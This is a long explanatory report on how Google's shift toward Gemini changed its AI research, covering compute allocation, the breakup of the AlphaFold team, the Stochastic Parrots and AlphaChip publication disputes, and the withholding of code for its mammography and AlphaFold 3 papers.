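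The change in priorities is clearest in how Google allocates computing power. Google still keeps a pool for individual researchers, but Dai told Bloomberg that it shrinks when the company is training a large model. In 2024 one such run led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and some people abandoned their work. Researchers who want more chips therefore tend to choose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, said that people who joined the big training run got computing power, promotion and some of the glory, while those who stayed out might get no chips at all. Lee had predicted both the rewards and the penalty in his essay.

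Researchers also compete for TPUs with Google's search and cloud divisions. The cloud division had more than $460 billion of contracted work still to deliver in spring 2026. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* relays a CNBC report that many researchers resent Google selling these chips to Anthropic, a rival. Google told Bloomberg that it balances the needs of customers and users against long-term research. Pichai has said that leaders make sure Google DeepMind has what it needs to build cutting-edge models.

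Most of the former researchers whom Bloomberg named have founded or joined start-ups, so their complaints also give investors a reason to back them. The Star notes that after Goldie's company raised $335 million, she had about as much computing power as Google had offered her to stay. But in its reply, Google does not contradict their main point, that frontier models come first. This priority affects publication as well as the choice of subject, because research that might improve the next Gemini would also help a competitor. Researchers who choose subjects for which they can get chips therefore move towards the work that Google has the most reason to keep secret.

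### The reassignment of AlphaFold's authors

The new priorities also affected DeepMind's best-known science project. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported, according to Nolan in Fortune, that Google DeepMind had reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors over the previous year. The newspaper had analysed job moves and spoken to people familiar with the matter, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*, and the company confirmed the moves. Some researchers went to projects built around Gemini, and others to enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion or Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Nearly a quarter of the laboratory's full-time authors had left altogether.

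The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* reports that John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, moved early in 2026 with his colleague Jonas Adler to "Code Strike", a team Google had formed to improve its models' programming. Both then left for Anthropic. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science work, told the Financial Times that for nine years its strategy had been to pursue grand challenges, each with a concrete goal, but that this strategy had now "evolved". The laboratory was also building Gemini-based systems to help scientists in many fields, and hoped these would eventually automate parts of research.

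Several scientists outside DeepMind saw little cause for alarm in the breakup of its AlphaFold team. In Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, John Moult, a co-founder of the CASP contest, says that DeepMind chose the problem because success would be easy to recognise, and that it succeeded. Debora Marks of Harvard Medical School asks why anyone would carry on with a finished job. A company spokesperson said that many of the moves happened more than a year earlier, which weakens the impression of a sudden purge in 2026. AlphaFold's public database and prediction server are still running, and other groups are extending its methods.

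Moult and Marks are persuasive about AlphaFold itself, although Moult lists related problems that remain open, such as predicting how a protein changes shape as it works. Their argument does not cover what the researchers did next. A researcher who moves to enzyme design is applying the old strategy to a new problem, while one who moves to Code Strike is a protein expert working in a commercial race. The same article says that Hassabis's decision to make AlphaFold free had reportedly caused friction inside Google, because it brought prestige but little direct revenue. A similar project would probably need a stronger commercial case today.

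### Did freedom produce the breakthroughs?

Lee credits Google Brain with the software libraries TensorFlow and JAX, TPUs, better translation and the transformer. He says they all began as pure research and now have a large effect on profits. He thinks managers could not have chosen these projects, because in the early years of deep learning nobody knew what it would be able to do.

The list is impressive, but Lee compiled it by looking for successes. A fair test would also include the failed projects and what they cost. DeepMind's record is a more serious problem for his view. AlphaGo and AlphaFold came from a laboratory where management gave more direction and set large teams a specific target. Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on AlphaGo, told Bloomberg he had ample computing power for it. Google made major discoveries under both systems, so letting researchers choose their own subjects cannot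 have been essential.

Both laboratories did work apart from Google's product schedule. The Transformer and AlphaGo teams did not have to show that their work would improve something Google was about to sell. That kind of freedom is more likely to have been the cause, and the Gemini programme reduced it most. Antonoglou's later experience on Gemini supports this. He thought the company was giving too little computing power to post-training, the stage that refines a model after its main training. He and his colleague Misha Laskin believed that reinforcement learning would be the next important advance, but they were not sure that Google would pursue it, and they left in 2024 to found a company.

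### Did it stop Google from using them?

Luan's account explains fairly well why Google Brain did not train something like GPT-3 first, but it explains less about Google as a whole. In 2017, the year of the transformer paper, DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate games for AlphaZero, its board-game program. Google could evidently gather thousands of chips for one project when a laboratory's leaders wanted it. But the company did not decide early to bet on language models, and neither did DeepMind, despite its more central management.

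DeepMind had already built a large model, Gopher, before ChatGPT came out, but the public could not use it. A shortage of large models therefore does not explain why OpenAI was first with a popular chatbot. By then the obstacle was the decision to release a product, which was made by managers, not by researchers trading credits. Lee says many of his colleagues felt that Google was sitting on groundbreaking work instead of using it, and that this did much to drive people away.

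Merging the laboratories did not immediately solve this problem. More than two years later, Semafor still judged that Google's models were improving faster than the products built on them. The evidence therefore supports a narrow version of the charge against Google Brain, that its market for chips made very large training runs hard to organise and probably delayed Google while OpenAI was building GPT-3. The failure to turn research into products also had other causes.

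### Gemini's lead and its delays

Lee expected the merger to fail because the clash between the two cultures would cancel out any gain in efficiency. By late 2025 that prediction looked wrong. Nolan reports that Gemini 3 outperformed all its rivals, and that OpenAI declared an internal emergency in response, just as Google had done after ChatGPT. In February 2026 Hassabis told Fortune that the picture of Google as a sleeping giant was out of date (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*).

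Google presented its next large model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, in May 2026 and promised it for June, but missed that date and another in mid-July. Three engineers blamed the delays on Google not prioritizing coding. One of them traced this to the summer of 2025, when Google was busy defending its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat, while rivals worked on models that could write software and complete long tasks unaided. An employee who had worked on training gave the same explanation in Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*. Google denied that low morale was holding back its models but accepted that it needed to improve at coding. In August, with Gemini 3.5 Pro still unreleased, a Google spokesperson told Nolan that the company was testing it. Google also said it had already begun training Gemini 4.

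Google had the same central organisation when it led and when it fell behind, so neither episode shows whether that organisation is better than the old one. They do show that when one plan governs most of the chips, a mistaken priority delays the whole programme. The engineer who described the coding mistake said that the company took months to recognise it. Correcting such a mistake then takes chips from other work. In that same summer of 2025, Dai photographed a board game he was playing and asked Gemini who was winning. Neither Gemini nor its rivals could tell. He concluded that he would never get enough computing power inside Google to work on the problem, and left to start a company to work on it.

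## Two papers Google would not clear, on language models and chip design

Google Brain researchers could choose their own projects but needed Google's approval to publish the results. Google withheld approval from two papers critical of its own work, one in 2020 and one in early 2022. The first was about the risks of large language models, which Google was already using in search. The second challenged a *Nature* paper in which Google researchers had reported that AI could lay out parts of computer chips at least as well as people could. Google said that neither paper met its standards. Each time, a researcher who had fought for the paper was out of the company within weeks.

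### The argument against ever larger models

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with colleagues. The paper is mostly a survey of other people's research, and is about whether language models can be too big.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" starts with the energy used to train language models. It cites an estimate that one training procedure, which included an automated search for the best network design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. It argues that this is unfair to people in places such as the Maldives, who suffer the effects of climate change while the models mainly serve English speakers.

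"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also criticises the text used to train language models. Developers collect it from the web, where some groups write far more than others. OpenAI chose the pages for GPT-2 by following links from Reddit, and surveys had found that 67 per cent of Reddit's American users were men and 64 per cent were aged 18 to 29. A model can pick up the prejudices in such text. The collections are too large for anyone to document properly, so outsiders cannot check what is in them. The researchers also feared that competition to build larger models was drawing effort away from research into systems that understand language.

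"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" takes its title from its view of what language models do. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and according to the paper a language model strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Readers nevertheless assume that fluent text expresses somebody's intention, which makes errors dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them". The paper recommends that developers consider energy use before they start, select and document their training data, and look for ways to improve models other than making them larger.

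None of this disclosed a trade secret, but Google had a commercial interest in the subject because one of these models already powered parts of its search results (Fortune, 2020).

### The order to withdraw the paper

By Google's own account, someone there approved the paper before the authors submitted it to a conference. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, complained in an email to staff that the authors had shared it only a day before the deadline, although internal review requires two weeks, and had not waited for the reviewers' comments (quoted in AI News, 2021). Gebru, however, wrote in an email to colleagues that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and had sent a draft to more than 30 researchers. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces both emails.

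At a meeting in November 2020, Megan Kacholia, a vice-president at Google Research, gave Gebru until 27 November to withdraw the paper or remove her own name and her Google colleagues' names from it. Gebru said that the meeting had appeared in her calendar a few hours beforehand, and that she learned the objections only later, when a manager read them to her from a confidential document.

Gebru refused to withdraw the paper without further discussion. Dean wrote in his email that she wanted to know whom he and Kacholia had consulted and exactly what feedback they had received, and that otherwise she would leave Google and work on an end date. DatacenterDynamics reports a similar account from Gebru's side, that she would resign after an appropriate amount of time. In early December Google replied that it could not meet her conditions, accepted her resignation with immediate effect and cut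 off her access to email.

Dean called this a resignation, but Gebru told VentureBeat that she had never offered to resign. Both were describing the same message, in which she set conditions and left open the date she might leave. Google rejected the conditions and chose the date itself, so "dismissed" seems more accurate, even though Gebru had raised the possibility of leaving.

More than 1,400 Google employees and about 1,900 other people signed a letter of protest, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). Some outside computer scientists also refused to review Google's papers until the company changed its position. Their refusal was awkward for Google, which VentureBeat described as the world's largest contributor to AI research conferences.

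In February 2021 Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, saying she had copied confidential files out of its systems. She had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru, a search that grew out of the dispute over the paper. In the same month, Bloomberg reported that Google would judge executives partly on goals for the diversity of their staff and would hire more people in human resources, but neither measure changed who could stop a paper. Dean apologised for how he had handled Gebru's departure.

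The conference accepted the paper after peer review, and it appeared in March 2021. The published version lists four authors: Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major of the University of Washington, and "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether", a transparent pseudonym for Mitchell. In the slides for a 2022 lecture, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender credits Mitchell under her real name, along with three collaborators not on the published list: Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson. Gebru later founded an independent research institute.

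### Dean's objections

Dean gave two scientific reasons for the decision. He said the paper discussed the environmental impact of large models but disregarded later research showing much greater efficiency, and that it raised concerns about bias without considering recent work on reducing it. A journal referee might well raise the same objections, because a survey is weaker when it leaves out evidence against its own argument.

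Missing references are easy to add, however. MIT Technology Review read the draft and found that its 128 references included some work on making models cheaper to run and on measuring their bias, though the authors thought this work had not gone far enough. Bender told the magazine she was open to adding more. Google could have asked for revisions before the final version, as conferences usually do when references are missing.

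The objections were also unusual for Google. Nicolas Le Roux, a researcher in its Montreal office, said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Similarly, eight current and former employees told Reuters that reviewers normally looked for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets.

The choice that Kacholia offered Gebru is more revealing, because taking five names off the paper would separate Google from the conclusions without correcting the account of energy use. Google could reply that it is responsible only for the quality of work published under its name. That is a reasonable position for an employer, but it is still a concern about reputation.

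On the available evidence, the decision looks more like protection of the company than a check on quality. The reviewers' full comments might change this judgement, since outsiders know them only through Dean's summary and Gebru's complaints. Records of other papers that reached reviewers a day before a deadline might change it too. Dean's explanation would be much more convincing if Google had also stopped some papers favourable to the company because of thin references or late submission.

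### The review for "sensitive topics"

Three weeks after Gebru's departure, Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) reported that the company had added another check that year. Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on certain subjects, including the analysis of faces and emotions and the classification of people by race, gender or politics. The list also included the oil industry, China, Israel, religion, self-driving vehicles, content recommendation systems, and any study of bias in Google's own services. According to an internal page, seemingly harmless projects increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. Three employees told the reporters, Dave and Dastin, that the policy had begun in June.

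Reuters found that Google had asked authors in at least three cases not to present its technology in a negative light. In the summer of 2020 a senior manager told researchers writing about recommendation systems, which YouTube uses to choose videos, to "take great care to strike a positive tone". A draft of their paper had warned that the technology could promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. The published version said that such systems could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. Researchers softened a reference to Google Translate's mistakes in a second paper. A third paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. After more than 100 emails between researchers and reviewers, its authors removed a passage on how this might break copyright or European privacy law.

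The manager who asked for a positive tone also told the authors not to hide from the real challenges, and a company's lawyers have good reason to question legal opinions from computer scientists. All three published papers kept their main findings. But every change that Reuters described favoured Google, and none corrected a scientific error. This is better evidence than either side offered in the Gebru dispute, because the reporters could compare drafts with the published papers. It also shows that Google was using its review for more than checking accuracy well before it began to hold back strategic papers for fear of competitors.

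### How a program learns to lay out a chip

The second dispute was over floorplanning, the stage of chip design when engineers decide where the components go. A typical block of a chip contains a few dozen to several hundred large components called macros, many of them memory, with a great many tiny components called standard cells placed around them. If connected components are far apart, the wires between them are long and signals may arrive late. If too many wires have to cross the same small area, they may not fit.

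In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues treated this as something like a board game. Their program divides the block into a grid and places the macros one at a time. A simpler procedure then arranges the standard cells in clusters, pulling connected clusters together and pushing overlapping ones apart. Finally, the program scores the whole layout with a formula:

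cost = wirelength + γ × density + λ × congestion

Wirelength is an estimate made before any wires exist. Density measures how full the most crowded parts of the grid are, congestion measures how many wires would pass through the busiest parts, and γ and λ set how much each of these counts. The program is trained by reinforcement learning, as DeepMind's Atari player was, and receives a higher reward for a lower cost. The cost is a stand-in for what engineers care about, such as the chip's real speed and power consumption, which they find out after commercial software has placed every cell and routed every wire.

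The researchers also let the program practise on 20 blocks before testing it on others, a step they called pre-training. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts at least as good as those of human designers on all key metrics. The main results came from five blocks of Google's own TPU chips. The researchers also claimed better results than RePlAce, a program from the University of California, San Diego, and than simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s. Simulated annealing starts with any layout and tries small changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps the improvements and sometimes accepts a change for the worse, to avoid getting stuck on a layout that no small change would improve.

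Google did not release the TPU blocks, and outsiders had no code until January 2022, seven months after publication. Patrick Madden, who studies chip design at Binghamton University, said he had never before seen a paper in the field without a good point of comparison. He noted in Inquirer's *Google faces internal battle over AI research on speeding chip design* (2022) that at least one of *Nature*'s reviewers had asked for results on standard test circuits. Google answered that comparison with a human was more relevant, and that software licences had kept it from mentioning some of its tests.

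### "Stronger Baselines"

Satrajit Chatterjee, a senior engineering manager at Google whose duties included evaluating the chip project, wrote "Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement" with colleagues and some outside experts. A baseline is the older method that researchers compare a new one with, and the title implied that the *Nature* authors had chosen weak ones. The group used 20 TPU blocks and 17 public circuits from IBM, and reported that simulated annealing and existing software could beat the AI.

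A committee at Google refused to clear the paper in February 2022. Its reasons are known mainly from *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), in which Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean defend the original research and quote a manager's sworn statement. The committee found the draft's conclusions "not scientifically backed by the experiments". Another Google team had reproduced the *Nature* results on the original data, which cast doubt on the much poorer results Chatterjee's group had obtained with the same method. The *Nature* authors had also given the committee short scripts that, they said, made the AI perform far better than the draft reported and beat the draft's improved version of annealing.

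After the committee's decision, the group hoped to take the matter to Sundar Pichai and Alphabet's board, according to Engadget's *Google fires another AI researcher who reportedly challenged findings*. Google dismissed Chatterjee in March and said it had cause, but did not explain the cause. Anna Goldie said that he had harassed her and Azalia Mirhoseini for years by spreading misinformation about them. His lawyer denied this and denied that he was responsible for the anonymous copy of "Stronger Baselines" that appeared online that month. Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice-president at Google Research, said the company had rigorously investigated the draft's technical claims, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Google researchers fired after questioning AI*.

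Chatterjee sued Google, and his *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023) accuses the company of wrongful termination and of breaking section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects employees who report suspected violations of the law. Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer's Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023) reported that a judge tentatively refused to dismiss these claims in July 2023. Such a ruling lets a case continue without deciding whether the accusations are true.

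Goldie and colleagues say Chatterjee admitted he had no reason to believe fraud had occurred. But in the sworn statement they quote, a Google investigator reports only that Chatterjee said he suspected fraud but had no evidence of it. That considerably weakens an accusation of fraud, but it has no bearing on whether simulated annealing works better.

### The test from San Diego

A group in San Diego tried to settle that question with designs anyone could obtain. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues used Google's released code, but parts of it were available only as compiled programs they could not read. They reverse-engineered two of these parts and published their own versions. They also found differences between the code and the *Nature* paper. The paper gave γ and λ as 0.01, for example, while Google engineers advised setting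 both to 0.5.

The group took three public processor designs, with 133, 220 and 324 macros, and prepared each for two manufacturing processes, making six test cases. Human experts, Google's program, simulated annealing and several other programs each placed the macros. The same commercial software then completed every layout, so the researchers could compare the finished designs as well as the scores on Google's cost formula. The table gives total wire length in millimetres for the older of the two processes.

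| Design | Google's program | Simulated annealing | Human experts | Commercial program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane (133 macros) | 4,894 | 4,014 | 4,681 | 4,057 |
| BlackParrot (220) | 36,845 | 30,927 | 25,916 | 23,144 |
| MemPool Group (324) | 123,330 | 125,682 | 107,598 | 102,907 |

Simulated annealing produced shorter wires than Google's program in five of the six cases, but Google's program did better in four cases on total negative slack, which adds up how late signals arrive. Human experts did better than Google's program on the two larger designs. The commercial program produced shorter wires than Google's in all six cases.

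Annealing also did better than Google's program on the measure that the program had learned to optimise. Over repeated runs on Ariane, the program's layouts averaged 0.106 for wirelength, 0.528 for density and 1.047 for congestion. With density and congestion each weighted at 0.5, the total cost is about 0.89. The figures for annealing were 0.086, 0.499 and 0.835, for a total of about 0.75. Annealing also had the lower cost on all 17 IBM circuits.

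Cheng and colleagues then tested whether layouts with a lower cost produced better chips. They ranked 15 of the AI's better Ariane layouts by cost and again by the quality of the finished design. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly, and 0 that they were unrelated. The correlation was 0.26 for wire length and 0.05 for power. This small sample of similar layouts from one design provides little evidence about how well the formula separates good layouts from terrible ones, but it suggests that further reductions in cost may bring little real benefit.

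### Nature's inquiry and the authors' reply

In September 2023 *Nature* attached a note to the 2021 paper, warning readers that its performance claims were in question and that the editors were investigating. Andrew Kahng, one of the San Diego researchers, retracted the favourable commentary he had written for *Nature* when the paper came out. A year later the journal removed its note and published an addendum by the original authors. In *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, Google DeepMind announced the addendum, named the method AlphaChip and released the weights of a pre-trained model.

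Goldie and colleagues treat this as a complete vindication. They quote a message from a *Nature* editor who wrote that, after a second round of peer review, there was "little that actually needs correcting". Igor Markov, a chip layout specialist, was not satisfied. In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), he objected that the addendum added results for only one more TPU block, which was also secret, and that outsiders did not know what data Google had used to pre-train the released model. If that data included a test circuit, the test would be unfair.

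Markov's article discusses "Stronger Baselines" as one of two separate evaluations of the Google method. Goldie and colleagues revealed that Markov had co-written "Stronger Baselines" without saying so, and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. These are serious omissions in an article presented as an independent comparison. They do not affect the San Diego results, although Kahng also had an interest, as RePlAce's senior author.

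*That Chip Has Sailed* concentrates on the San Diego test. It objects mainly that Cheng and colleagues skipped pre-training, and compares this to judging AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game of Go. In the *Nature* paper, a program without pre-training took 48 hours on Ariane to approach what a pre-trained one achieved in six. The San Diego group also used 26 processes to collect experience, compared with 512 in *Nature*, and eight GPUs, compared with 16. According to the reply, training also stopped too early on at least four designs, and the manufacturing processes were much older than those Google used.

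"That Chip Has Sailed" also cites the use of AlphaChip in Google's own chips. Engineers used 10, 15 and 25 AlphaChip layouts in three successive generations of TPU. In a blind comparison on 20 TPU blocks in 2020, AlphaChip beat one commercial program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with the rest tied. The commercial programs' licences forbid Google to publish these comparisons in detail. Google would hardly accept bad layouts in such expensive chips just to support a research paper, so the method must be useful there. But this does not show that simulated annealing, given the same computers, would have done worse on the same blocks.

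### A second test, with pre-training

Cheng and colleagues answered the criticisms with new experiments in an updated paper, which a peer-reviewed journal accepted in December 2025. They started from the pre-trained model Google had released in 2024, trained for twice as many rounds, and raised the number of collecting processes from 26 to 256. They also added modern designs, including Google's own public version of Ariane, and enlarged that design by copying it two and four times.

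Simulated annealing still performed better. On the largest version, with 532 macros, AlphaChip reached a cost of 0.707 after 189 hours on eight GPUs and 576 processor threads. Annealing reached a slightly lower cost, 0.693, in 10 hours on 80 threads, and its estimated wire length was 12 per cent shorter.

Some of the new results supported Google. Without pre-training, the program failed to learn the largest design, so Goldie and colleagues were right that the first test had left out something important. The San Diego group had also reported in 2023 that the program benefited from location data supplied by commercial software, a point the *Nature* paper had not mentioned, but that advantage disappeared with the newer code. On three versions of the ordinary Ariane design, however, training from scratch took about as long as starting from a pre-trained model. Google had reported 48 hours from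 scratch and six hours with pre-training.

The new test still used half the GPUs and half the collecting processes reported in *Nature*. Cheng and colleagues reply that more processes added little speed, and that Google's researchers had recommended the eight-GPU set-up in a later paper. As of November 2025, Cheng's group knew of no successful outside reproduction of the *Nature* claims published in any journal or conference. Nobody outside Google can repeat the original experiment exactly, because the TPU blocks remain secret.

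### Was the committee right to refuse?

Google had a better case for refusing "Stronger Baselines" than for stopping *Stochastic Parrots*. The committee gave a testable technical reason and had a successful replication as evidence against the draft. If Chatterjee's group had run the AI badly, the comparison with annealing was worthless, and a good journal would have rejected it too.

In 2023, Cheng and colleagues in San Diego ran Google's public code on the 17 IBM circuits. On 15 of them, the AI's layouts had longer estimated wires than the rejected draft, "Stronger Baselines", had reported for Google's method. This makes it less likely that Chatterjee's group had handicapped the AI, although the San Diego group had not used pre-training either. Google could clear up much of the remaining doubt by publishing the scripts that the *Nature* authors gave the committee, since anyone could then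 run them on the IBM circuits.

Goldie and colleagues' claim that the committee was independent is harder to defend, because its members worked for a company whose head of AI research, Dean, was an author of the paper being criticized. Google also appears to have applied unequal standards. It had let the *Nature* paper go out with its main evidence on secret chip blocks, yet it refused a critique that included 17 public circuits. Even if the committee judged the draft honestly, Google could have let the critics correct their experiments and publish them beside a reply from Goldie and Mirhoseini. Outside specialists would then have had both sets of results in 2022, instead of a leaked manuscript and a company statement.

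## AlphaFold 3 and papers published without code

*Nature* had already published a Google paper without code in January 2020, before the chip-design paper. That paper, by McKinney and colleagues, described an AI system for reading mammograms, the X-ray images doctors use to screen for breast cancer. The system did better than radiologists in some settings. Other scientists complained that they could not reproduce the work, and critics made many of the same arguments in May 2024, when *Nature* published AlphaFold 3 without its code.

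### The breast-cancer paper

The mammogram system combined three neural networks, which assessed single lesions, whole breasts and complete cases. In *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the system's paper omitted several settings needed to train the networks. For two of the three, it did not give the learning rate, which controls how far a network adjusts after each batch of examples. It also left out the settings for the random changes the team made to its training images, a common way to stop a network from relying on details of particular pictures.

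McKinney's team had said it couldn't release its training code because the code depended too heavily on Google's internal tools and hardware. Haibe-Kains and colleagues answered that Google could have published the code anyway, with a small artificial data set to show how it worked. Even if the mammograms had to stay private, they argued, Google could have released the model's predictions and the correct answers so others could check the statistics. Without such material, they wrote, the paper was "a promotion of a closed technology".

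McKinney and six colleagues replied in the same issue. Their larger data set came from OPTIMAM, a British database Google had helped to fund. Any researcher could apply to use it, and another group had already published results from it. The second set came from an American hospital system, and Google had no right to pass it on. The researchers supplied the missing settings in an addendum. They said that most of the work built on software Google had already made open source, and that much of the remaining code moved data around and coordinated Google's own computers. They said they withheld the trained model because regulators often class such software as a medical device, because its weights might reveal something about the patients in the training data, and because medical technology has to remain financially sustainable.

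The reply is convincing about patient data but less so about the code. If the unreleased part was of little use outside Google, publishing it would have disclosed little of value, and the missing settings had just shown that a written description can omit details other researchers need. The reply also did not take up the suggestion to release the predictions.

### What AlphaFold 3 can predict

AlphaFold 3 raised no patient privacy questions. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (2024) states that all the scientific data sets used for the model are freely available. Abramson, Adler and colleagues worked at Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company.

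AlphaFold-Multimer, a later version of AlphaFold 2, could already predict how several proteins fit together. AlphaFold 3 can also include DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules in the same prediction. This matters for medicine because many drugs are small molecules that work by fitting into a pocket on a protein.

The user enters the sequences of the proteins and nucleic acids, and a line of text describing the chemical structure of each small molecule. The network computes how each part of the complex relates to the others. It then places the atoms at random and corrects their positions step by step, much as an image generator turns random noise into a picture. Different random starts can give different structures, so the program normally makes 25 predictions from five starts and ranks them by its own estimate of their accuracy.

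The team tested AlphaFold 3 on small molecules using 428 protein structures from PoseBusters, a public test set. A prediction succeeded if the small molecule's atoms were, on average, less than two ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre) from their true positions. AlphaFold 3 succeeded much more often than Vina, a standard program for this task, even though only Vina received the protein's real structure. AlphaFold 3 was also better than AlphaFold-Multimer at predicting how antibodies attach to their targets.

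The paper openly reports the program's faults. In 4.4 per cent of the PoseBusters cases, the program produced a mirror image of part of a molecule, which can behave differently in the body. It sometimes predicted a neat structure for a part of a protein that has no fixed shape. It also showed molecules as static. One protein is open when alone and closed when it holds a drug, but the program predicted the closed form in both cases.

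### What the reviewer did not get

With the paper, Google DeepMind released pseudocode and a free web server for non-commercial use. The server initially accepted 10 requests a day, and soon 20. It offered only a fixed list of small molecules, so a chemist could not enter a newly designed drug, although drug discovery was AlphaFold 3's main selling point.

The antibody test shows how little an outsider could check this way. For each of its 71 complexes, the team chose the best prediction from 1,000 random starts. If each start had counted as one request, a single user would have needed more than 19 years to repeat the test at ten requests a day. One reader commented on Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* that a dozen students with 20 requests a day each could run 7,000 predictions a month. That would shorten the antibody test to about ten months, but the server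 would still not accept new drugs.

Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia, who reviewed the manuscript for *Nature*, repeatedly asked for the code and did not get it. According to the trade magazine GEN, he told the editors that publishing without code would be a mistake, and he never had the chance to review the revised version, although he contacted the journal several times. His review described how other scientists had used AlphaFold 2's open code to build their own servers, run predictions in bulk and adapt the program to particular kinds of protein. He called AlphaFold 3's release "a big step backwards".

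Dunbrack could not use pseudocode to check whether the program gave the results in the paper, so his complaint concerns *Nature* as much as Google. Unlike AlphaFold 2, AlphaFold 3 had not won a blind contest before publication, so readers depended on its developers' own tests.

### The open letter and *Nature*'s defence

Dunbrack and nine other scientists, led by Stephanie Wankowicz of the University of California, San Francisco, wrote to the editors. They objected to the use of a journal for an announcement and argued that other groups would need months to turn the pseudocode into a working program, and even then could not be sure that it matched the original. They also accused *Nature* of applying its policy on code unequally. Haibe-Kains, who had led the criticism of the breast-cancer paper, signed the letter.

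Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind and Max Jaderberg of Isomorphic Labs announced on X that they would release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. The letter had more than 500 signatures at the time of the announcement and more than 1,000 by the end of May.

Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, told Retraction Watch that the journal tries to make code available but accepts that some authors cannot share it openly. She said the editors consider many factors, including biosecurity, and ask for an alternative such as pseudocode when they allow an exception. An editorial on 22 May added that private companies fund most of the world's research and leave much of it unpublished. *Nature* wanted to encourage these companies' scientists to submit work for peer review.

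Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, told GEN that this was a double standard because the journal expects academics to provide their code. He feared it would lower standards of openness across the field. Anshul Kundaje of Stanford University, who had also signed the 2020 criticism, wrote that *Nature* had published an advertisement.

The editorial has a point about incentives, because a company can choose not to submit. But *Nature* would also lose attention and citations if Google published a paper like AlphaFold 3 elsewhere. Its editors therefore had their own reason to be lenient with Google, which they would not have had with an unknown university group.

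### Code in November, weights on request

Google DeepMind released the AlphaFold 3 code on 11 November 2024, as promised, six months and three days after the paper appeared. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) reported that the code and weights were available for non-commercial purposes. *Nature* recorded the release in *Addendum* (2024) on 27 November. The release included only inference code, which runs the trained model but cannot train a new one.

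Anyone could download the code, under a licence that prohibited commercial use. The weights had stricter terms. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* request form, only people working for non-commercial organisations, such as universities and government bodies, may use them, and Google has sole discretion over who receives them. Recipients may not pass the weights to another institution, use them in research for a company, or train a similar model on the program's predictions. Each copy contains an identifier that lets Google trace it to the person who requested it.

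Google has since relaxed the licence for the code in DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* package to Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use, but the weights are still available only on request and under separate terms. A company can therefore run the program if it gets weights elsewhere. *AlphaFold3-family model weights, converted to run in one package* makes this practical by providing seven independently trained models that run in a modified copy of the code.

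The protest probably had some effect, since the promise of a release came so soon after it, though Google may already have been considering one. The signatories got most of what they had asked for. Academics could now run large tests with any molecule, but nobody outside the company could retrain the model with DeepMind's own code, and drug companies had no access to the weights.

### Biosecurity or business

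People at Google and *Nature* gave different reasons for withholding the code in May. Kohli gave a commercial reason, telling a *Nature* reporter that Google DeepMind wanted scientists to have access without "compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". Isomorphic was already using AlphaFold 3 on its own projects and with pharmaceutical companies, and it would have less to sell if every drug company could run the same program.

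Biosecurity was another possible reason, since someone might use the model to design a toxin or a more dangerous virus. Skipper mentioned it among the things editors consider in general, but did not say that it had decided this case. John Jumper, one of the paper's senior authors, told the press that the team had consulted more than 50 experts in biosecurity, bioethics and AI safety. They had concluded that the benefits to science far outweighed the small additional risk.

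In Undark's *Why AlphaFold 3 Needs to Be Open Source*, Bryce Johnson, a doctoral student in computer science who had signed the open letter, compared AlphaFold 3 with AlphaMissense, an earlier DeepMind model that helps researchers understand rare genetic diseases. When DeepMind published AlphaMissense in *Science* in September 2023, it released the source code but withheld parts of the model, and said openly that it withheld them to prevent unsafe uses. Johnson argued that if Google DeepMind had been equally worried about AlphaFold 3, it could have given the same explanation and released the code in the same way.

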